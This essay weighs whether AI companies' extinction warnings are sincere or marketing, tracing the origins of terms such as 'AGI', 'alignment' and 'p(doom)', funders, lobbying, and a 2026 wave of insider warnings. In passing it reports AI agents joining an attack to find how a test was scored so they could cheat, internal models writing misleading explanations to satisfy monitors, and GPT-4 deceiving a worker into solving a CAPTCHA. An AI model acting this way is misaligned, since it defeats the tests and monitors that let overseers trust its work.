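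Bostrom had no AI product to sell. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. Someone trying to sell AI probably wouldn't have ranked it below the end of a simulation, though the list doesn't help the paper's reputation among people who find the subject silly.

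The vocabulary reached mainstream journals later. Bostrom (2012) developed the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy*. He complained that a search of one academic database found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. In 2024 the Stanford economist Charles Jones used "existential risk" in the title of an article in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

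### "Artificial general intelligence"

Two sets of people independently coined the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, did so first, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He feared that machines able to replace people throughout industry and the armed forces would set off an arms race, because a country could then order its war machine "into action without delay or resistance".

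Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines AGI as machines that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. The machines need not be conscious or have any ability the job doesn't require, which already answers Philip Ball's complaint that AGI leaves out empathy.

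Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with abilities at the human level and beyond, and they thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term, but he used it and spread it, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He concedes that no real system will be completely general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined.

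The claim of a commercial origin fits "AGI" better than the other terms. Goertzel ran a small AI company, Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI's 2018 charter redefined AGI in terms of "economically valuable work". But the term first appeared in a warning about war, and Goertzel was looking for a less provocative book title in 2002.

### "Instrumental convergence" and "alignment"

"Instrumental convergence" is the thesis that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted on his website in November 2007 and presented at the first AGI conference in 2008. He called these tendencies "drives". He was president of Self-Aware Systems, a small firm in Palo Alto, so someone from an AI company did publish an early version of the argument. In the abstract, however, he warned that AI systems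 will do harm unless their designers take great care. Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the thesis its present name in 2012 in the refereed journal *Minds and Machines*. By 2021 a mathematical paper on whether optimal behaviour tends to seek power had passed review at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

"Alignment" came into use in 2014. That November, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, wrote on the website Edge that a machine's goals might not be perfectly aligned with human values. The next month, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released the technical report *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Neither text was peer-reviewed, and it is hard to say who deserves credit for the term. Russell and his students brought "value alignment" to the NeurIPS conference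 in 2016.

OpenAI and other companies then broadened "alignment" to include training a chatbot to follow instructions and be polite, which customers want anyway. OpenAI also coined "superalignment" as the name of a team it set up in 2023 and dissolved the following year. These examples best support the milder charge that industry took over a vocabulary it did not invent.

### "P(doom)" and "gradual disempowerment"

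"P(doom)" best fits the charge of insider jargon. Its earliest known use is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, on 25 May 2009. It remained shorthand, and something of a dark joke, among the forum's regulars and AI researchers until 2023, when the release of GPT-4 brought the subject into newspapers.

Tyler, who apparently coined "p(doom)", was sceptical of warnings about doom. Other users of the forum where the term originated complained that he kept comparing people worried about existential risk to doomsday cults. One took him to mean that the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, spread fear to raise money, and replied that charities for earthworms probably raised more. So people on the forum were already arguing about whether doom was a fundraising trick.

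Shendruk is therefore right about the jargon, but if she means that the industry invented it, she is wrong. People who worry about AI have made the same complaint. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, calls the term a shibboleth of the "X-risk subculture" and an easy target for outsiders, and advises saying "It's risky" instead. The term has nevertheless reached a refereed journal, *Economic Modelling*, which in 2026 published "The economics of p(doom)" by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner.

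The newest term has a more conventional origin, the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five colleagues posted in January 2025. They argued that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work that makes these institutions responsive to people. Reviewers for ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted a version that year. The authors worked at universities and nonprofits, though one, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, had earlier led a safety team at Anthropic.

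| Term | Who and when | Venue | Position at the time | Refereed at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Edited series | Oxford and Atlas laboratory | No |
| Superintelligence | No clear coiner; Bostrom's definition, 1998 | Futures-studies journal | London School of Economics | Unclear |
| Existential risk | Bostrom, 2002 | Transhumanist journal | Yale; founder of the journal | Yes, in a small circle |
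| Artificial general intelligence | Gubrud, 1997; Legg, about 2002 | Nanotechnology conference; book title | University of Maryland; AI researcher | No |
| Instrumental convergence | Bostrom, 2012, after Omohundro, 2008 | Philosophy journal | Oxford; own small AI firm | Yes |
| Alignment | Russell; Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Website; technical report | Berkeley; MIRI | No |
| P(doom) | Tyler, 2009 | Forum comment | Programmer | No |
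| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Preprint | Universities and nonprofits | Within months |

Half of these terms began outside refereed research, so it is fair to object when someone presents the vocabulary as the product of ordinary science. No company that builds leading AI models coined any of them. The closest cases are Omohundro's firm, which contributed an idea but not its name, and the circle around Goertzel, which reinvented a name that Gubrud had already used. Universities produced more of the terms than business did, but the same few people were involved repeatedly. Bostrom alone coined two terms and defined a third. He first presented "existential risk" at a Foresight Institute gathering, and Gubrud had brought "artificial general intelligence" to an earlier one about four years before.

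### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the best case that this small circle matters. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to the movement they now criticise. Their paper on "the TESCREAL bundle" came out in April 2024 in *First Monday*, a peer-reviewed online journal. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members of the four older movements look forward to technology remaking humanity. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways of doing good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

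Gebru and Torres begin their history with eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society, and they argue that later transhumanists kept the aim of improving the species but changed the methods. Overlapping groups then came to believe that AGI would lead to utopia if it goes well and extinction if it goes badly. In the paper's account, people who believed this story founded and financed the companies now racing to build AGI, and the story lets those companies present the race as a service to humanity while the harms fall on other people. Gebru and Torres also object on engineering grounds, independent of this history, that nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build systems for defined tasks.

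Several links in this chain are easy to confirm. In his 2002 article, Bostrom counts as an existential disaster any outcome in which human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become "posthuman". Someone who doesn't want to become posthuman could reasonably object to putting that outcome in the same category as everybody's death. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that the definition puts planetary violence that leaves survivors in a lesser class of risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked in the field, criticised its "techno-utopian" approach in 2021. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

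The history also weakens the marketing theory. If futurists were using these words in mailing lists and obscure journals before OpenAI existed, nobody coined them to sell its products. The ideology may have produced the companies, as Gebru and Torres think, but in that case the executives are more likely to believe in it than to be using it cynically.

James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who once edited Bostrom's journal, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the TESCREAL account resembles a conspiracy theory, because it turns loose associations into a single programme and ignores the left-wing strands of futurism. Ozy Brennan objected in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, that the label groups together people who disagree widely. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while other people under the same label want to build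 it as fast as possible. Gebru and Torres can answer that both camps think AGI would decide humanity's future, but Turing and Wiener thought something similar about intelligent machines and were not part of the bundle. The claim of descent from eugenics is the weakest part of the account, since few people who now worry about AI got the worry from Huxley, and an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true.

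### A community and its funders

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton did a less sweeping study for the same issue of *First Monday*. To see how AI safety had grown into a field, they examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that these activities reinforce one another. A student might come across the idea of extinction risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation that takes the risk as given, win a prize for an essay on it and then take a job with people who followed the same path. Members of the field have since spread through companies, universities and government.

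This is a real hazard, because people who read the same posts and hire one another can mistake agreement for confirmation, and a forum comment can gain authority through repetition. But most new academic fields recruit in a similar way, and the study was not designed to test whether this field's claims are false. The hazard is a reason to give more weight to people who came to the field late and from elsewhere, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had built their reputations in machine learning decades before they began issuing warnings.

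Much of the money came from people who had made fortunes in technology. The internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins helped Yudkowsky start the Singularity Institute in 2000, originally to hasten the arrival of AI, and Peter Thiel later funded it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supported MIRI and helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The largest regular funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

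Some of these donors also had stakes in AI companies. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in that round. Musk co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic. At the time, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also paying for safety research through a charitable fund, which collapsed with the exchange in 2022. Critics are right to want such interests disclosed. But MIRI and Bostrom wrote about the danger years before most of these investments, and MIRI's donors have paid for some of the harshest attacks on the companies.

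### The critics' own words

Sceptics have coined words too, with similarly mixed results on the same test. Lee Vinsel introduced "criti-hype" in February 2021 in a post on the blogging site Medium, which, like Tyler's comment, was not refereed. "TESCREAL" circulated in talks, social media posts and magazine articles in 2023, a year before the *First Monday* paper. It is at least as much an insiders' word as "x-risk", and its meaning is harder to guess. The people who coined it also depend on philanthropists. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

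The word "doomer" seems to predate its use for AI. People on internet forums about the end of cheap oil were using it by 2008, and a gloomy cartoon character made it popular a decade later. *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that the word may have started without malice, but objects that it turns a belief, which evidence might change, into an identity and sorts people into tribes. The same objection applies to "TESCREAList".

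"Stochastic parrot", the critics' most successful coinage, was introduced by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in a refereed paper at a computer-science conference on fairness in March 2021. They meant a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Gebru and Mitchell worked at Google when they wrote it. Judged by employer alone, the phrase therefore has a better claim to have come from an AI company than "existential risk" does, although Google had asked its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it.

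## Whether the warnings are marketing

The history of the vocabulary does not settle whether the warnings are a sales pitch, because a company can sell with words that somebody else invented. If they are a sales pitch, we would expect the people with the most AI to sell to warn first and loudest, and their companies to ask for rules that favour them. We would also expect employees to privately disbelieve what their employers say in public, and the warnings to help bring in customers or investors.

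### Which executives warn

Turing and Wiener gave their warnings about half a century before the people who now sell AI gave theirs. How loudly the sellers warn depends on the company. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, has been saying so for over a decade. The leaders of the larger technology companies mostly keep quiet or scoff. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. That month a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, and he called for regulation without answering the question.

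Jensen Huang is the hardest case for the marketing theory to explain. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train large AI models and has gained more from the boom than almost any other company. He would benefit from spreading fear if fear sold AI, but he told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Zuckerberg seems to have thought that fear was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

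A few executives at the big companies admit the risk. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai of Google said on a podcast that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", but he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows. In August 2026 a Google DeepMind executive told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction are not zero, which would be weak marketing.

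A defender of the marketing theory could limit it to the companies that specialise in building the leading models. Such a company can frighten people about AI in general and then offer its own as the careful alternative, a strategy that doesn't suit Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, calls the strategy playing saviour. The description fits Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety.

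The marketing explanation fits OpenAI much less well. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, he testified under oath to the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal read that line back to him and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs, and Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that he still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. That November Altman said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that by May 2026 he had become more cheerful about jobs too, while Anthropic's Chris Olah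 warned that AI might displace workers "at very large scale".

Altman warned most plainly when he had nothing to sell, and he became more optimistic as OpenAI's business grew. Critics can fairly suspect that he says whatever is useful, since fear of extinction helped OpenAI attract researchers and donors at the start. But once he had customers, he evidently thought they would prefer optimism. Amodei also changed his public emphasis for a time. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer.

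Private messages give a better idea of what OpenAI's founders believed. In a 2017 email made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They had no product to advertise and no public audience. The email shows that they privately thought the technology could be disastrous, although it describes a dictatorship rather than extinction.

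### What the companies lobbied for

At the 2023 hearing Altman also asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful models. This is good evidence for regulatory capture, because OpenAI could afford a licence and a start-up might not be able to. But two years later he told another Senate committee that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead.

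OpenAI also lobbied in Europe. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, published by *TIME* in 2023, it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and should not face the strict duties that the draft AI Act placed on such systems. In late 2023 the French and German governments tried to replace binding duties on the most powerful general-purpose models with self-regulation. The start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, neither of them known for warning about extinction, had pressed for this. The final Act of 2024 nevertheless put extra duties on these models, and its preamble mentions loss of control as one of the reasons.

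In 2024 the companies took positions on SB 1047, a California bill written largely in response to catastrophic risk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and could have been sued if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. The bill exempted most small companies, so large ones would have had little reason to want it as a way to hurt them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Some opponents did argue that it would discourage open release, since a developer can't shut down a model that other people have downloaded. Anthropic asked for amendments that would weaken the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After getting some of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed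 it.

*The Psychology of AI Doom* points to another motive, since people who sell help with compliance gain from having more rules. It accuses a prominent backer of SB 1047 of this conflict of interest, presumably Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation sponsored the bill and who had co-founded a company that tests AI systems. After critics raised it, he said he would give up his stake. The conflict was real while it lasted, but Hendrycks was not one of the big developers, which opposed the bill.

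Anthropic's support for a later California law, SB 53, fits the charge of regulatory capture better. The law, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic already published most of this, so the law changed little for Anthropic but made its competitors catch up. David Sacks made his accusation of fear-mongering two weeks after the signing. But the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law is a poor way to keep out newcomers.

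Much of the industry was meanwhile trying to get rid of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on them, and that December supporters of a federal override failed to get it into the annual defence bill, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* records. The political fund Leading the Future supports candidates who want light national rules. It started with over $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

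Someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. As Wiblin describes it in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the Commerce Secretary would personally have to approve a detailed case and take it to one particular court in Washington to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give the regulator's view no special weight, and any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. The draft would also bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for people who want to reduce this kind of risk, doubts that even a credible 10% chance of extinction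 within a year would count as "present or impending" danger.

The draft is the most damaging item in Anthropic's lobbying record. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe as high as 25%, yet his company proposed an emergency brake that officials could hardly use. The draft is good evidence that Anthropic protects its own freedom. But a company spreading fear to get strict rules would not write rules this loose. Across all these bills, companies mostly resisted rules that would bind them, whether or not their leaders warned about extinction.

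### Where the tobacco comparison breaks down

The record on lobbying also bears on Kayser-Bril's comparison with the tobacco industry. He argues that in 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and that laws on these threatened the companies' profits, so talk of the end of civilisation was a useful diversion. He claims that Musk had already used this tactic in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary high-speed transport system, to stop a planned Californian railway. But California started building the railway in 2015. The EU kept its rules on discrimination in the AI Act and added the duties on powerful models, partly because people were worried about losing control of them. So if anyone planned a diversion, they ended up with additional rules, although the EU has since postponed some of the others.

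A bigger difference between the two industries is that AI companies publicise the danger themselves, as Kayser-Bril grants. The tobacco case was a scandal because cigarette makers had private evidence that smoking caused cancer and denied it in public. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company that was alarmed in private but calm in public, and OpenAI has given people some reason to suspect this. In 2024 journalists discovered that it had made departing employees choose between signing an agreement not to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had removed the provision. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* describes how 13 current and former employees of AI companies then asked for the right to warn the public, including about extinction. Plenty of companies restrict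 what former staff can say about them, so the agreements don't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything about extinction. But a company that regarded alarmed employees as good advertising would have had little reason to silence them.

### The Coxon and Hubinger affair

People were already uneasy about AI by September 2026. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how a test was scored so that they could cheat on it. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research established this at OpenAI's invitation, according to Smartmania, a Czech technology site. Hundreds of AI employees signed an open letter that month calling for a slowdown. On 8 September Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast",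 as Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports.

A few hours later Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post. He was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

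Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to this post. He said Coxon was correct and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* also includes statements by Hubinger that many accounts left out. He said that current models are not an extinction threat and that Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

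Coxon made a similar distinction on CNN, saying there was no risk of extinction "right now" because today's models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He was less careful about dates elsewhere, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 and *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic talked about the "endgame" and "crunch time".

Others soon joined in. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, supported Coxon in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. Paul Christiano used to lead alignment at OpenAI and joined its board that week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon and wrote that if it happened "most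 people could die". Geoffrey Hinton, who called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", is harder to dismiss as a salesman because he has left Google. But he had been giving a 10–20% chance of extinction for some time, so his support shouldn't count as a new assessment.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed. This didn't satisfy Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot,'" he told Reuters. He thought the companies exaggerated how much they needed one another's agreement, and said people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". The essay can also be read cynically, because an agreed pace would help the leading companies stay ahead.

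Many people called Hubinger's post either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", and Axios points out that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. A claim that a product is powerful might appeal to customers, but Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling the future versions it was racing to build, which is an obvious fault in an advertisement.

Coxon's critics questioned his personal motives. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* describes him as a junior employee without specialised knowledge, objects that news reports left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic, and suggests that he joined already intending to quit. If he did, he may have wanted attention, but someone who joins a company in order to denounce it is unlikely to be trying to market it.

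### What other employees believe

When the BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings, the replies included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated, because he gave so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

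This shows that the fear is far from universal, but not that the people who warn are pretending, because the doubters spoke only for themselves. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and has since founded a safety research company, gave the BBC a different explanation for some of the laughter. He said people in the industry had been discussing the idea for years and had not woken up the previous week suddenly afraid that AI would kill everyone.

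Late in September, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Irving. The employees said their concerns were sincere and not marketing, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the leading companies were racing one another "kind of blindfolded", and that he didn't know whether the result would be a cure for cancer, mass unemployment or everybody's death.

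People engaged in marketing would say that too. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should be suspicious of her because the company pays her, an answer that Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* considers the most honest of the series. To explain why someone so worried would stay, Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the danger. Outsiders can't check whether he believes this, but people could stay for that reason, so keeping the job is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the danger.

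Palisade admits that its sample is biased. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to take part, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, and it initially published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. The videos therefore can't show how common the fear is, but they do show that it extends beyond Anthropic, which has shares to sell, because only one of the 12, former employee Jeffrey Ladish, had worked there.

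The broadest insider account came two months later, on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their reasons. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat, and the most advanced internal models reportedly write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic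 and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

Nobody outside Axios can tell how it chose these sources or whether they are typical. Their anonymity weakens the objection that whistleblowers profit from speaking out, because unnamed sources can't turn the publicity into book deals. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety, which a company would be unlikely to plant as marketing.

Employees can also lose their jobs. That autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. The three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had been objecting internally to new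 designs that would make AI harder to understand. The firings don't prove retaliation, but they must make others at OpenAI more nervous about talking to outsiders.

Not every resignation in protest should count as support for Hubinger's 10% either, because people don't always leave over fear of extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over what he considered a careless culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi supports him but notes that Robinson's worries are mostly about dangers more ordinary than extinction.

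A representative survey of employees would be much more useful than any of this. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about their concerns and how their companies handle risk. It has promised a report, but the results may not be representative because staff choose whether to answer.

### Whether fear sells

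Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, grants that a product could sound too powerful not to buy if it might kill everyone. But he thinks the hearings and pauses that the warnings invite would hurt the companies far more than the hype would help them. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he writes. The political reaction supports him. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

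The opposing view is that warnings about an AI's dangers advertise its power. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example from the report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. According to the report, the model pretended to be a person with poor eyesight and got a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI's account left out the prompts and other help that human testers had given the model. The writer Yuval Noah Harari and others retold the story, and the public was frightened and impressed. The article calls this perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy", and asks why else a company would volunteer a document that makes its product sound scarier than it is. That question has less force now that California requires large developers to publish such reports, as it has since January 2026, but the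 complaint about the omission is still fair.

A story about a clever, deceitful model could help sell it, because the story suggests that the model can do difficult things. To find weaknesses in its own computers, a bank might buy a model that can break into them. It would have no reason to buy one that it expected to escape its makers' control and kill people. Warnings of danger can be good advertising as long as buyers expect to control the model, but the extinction warning is about losing control.

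Investors, unlike customers, can profit from a technology for years before it goes wrong. *Russell's Teapot*, published by the economics institute INET, says that chief executives make unfalsifiable predictions, including of extinction, to keep investors "enthralled". Outlook Business' *Are Silicon Valley Techbros Overhyping the AI Job Threat?* observes that Amodei's warnings became more frequent as Anthropic's share offering approached. Those warnings were about jobs, though, and a machine that does the work of paid employees has an obvious market. Amodei's 10–25% estimate of catastrophe dates from 2023, about two years before Anthropic reportedly began preparing the offering.

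Warnings can also affect recruitment. Fear of a careless competitor has attracted talented people to both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wiblin, however, the companies also fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people.

### What the share offering can show

In late September Reuters reported that Anthropic would warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law lets investors sue if a company leaves an important risk out of its offering documents, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The warning is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders are afraid. It is also poor evidence of marketing, because the risk section lists reasons not to invest.

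Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November raised about $81 billion, the most on record, and the share price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The September warnings clearly hadn't scared investors away, although Kantrowitz had thought they might slow the momentum. But the offering can't show that the warnings helped, because investors were also considering Anthropic's revenue and what its models could do. That same week, one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. Measuring the warnings' effect would require knowing what the share price would have been if Coxon and Hubinger had kept quiet.

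The later share price is no easier to interpret. On 24 November, the day Axios published its report, the shares fell below the offer price for the first time, in premarket trading. IBTimes UK mentions the two events together but doesn't say that one caused the other. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to *Fortune*. Depending on which date they picked, someone could argue that fear drives investors away or that it attracts them. A better test would compare the price change just after each of several unexpected warnings with the changes at similar companies. Anthropic had no public share price when Coxon resigned, so nobody can run this test on the most famous warning.

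### Sincerity, benefit and truth

Most of the researchers who give these warnings probably mean them. Otherwise, current and former employees of several competing companies, some of them anonymous, would have to be keeping up the same pretence while accusing their bosses of recklessness. Executives deserve more suspicion. Altman's public statements have changed with his circumstances, and Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than Amodei's stated fears seem to require. We can't tell from this what share of the industry's staff is afraid.

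Whistleblowers gain attention from the warnings, and a company known for caution can gain when people fear its competitors. But benefiting from a warning doesn't prove that the benefit was the motive, and the warnings also give governments reasons to restrict the companies. No one has measured whether the companies benefit overall, so critics who call the warnings a successful sales strategy are assuming that they do.

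Whether the warnings are sincere is a separate question from whether AI will kill everyone. Sincerity might be weak evidence of the danger, because insiders see models that the public doesn't and may be frightened by something important. But Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models can't cause extinction. Their warnings depend on a forecast about much stronger systems, and people with no job or shares in the industry can also examine the reasons for that forecast.

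## Experiments on whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Even a sincere warning about extinction can do harm if it draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Critics such as Bender and Stilgoe believe that this happens. Readers may have a limited capacity for worry, so that someone frightened by a story about superintelligence cares less about biased hiring software. Or the limit may be institutional, as Richards and colleagues argued, because legislatures, funders and newsrooms have limited time and money. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out a version of this concern in which the neglected harms fall mainly on marginalised communities.

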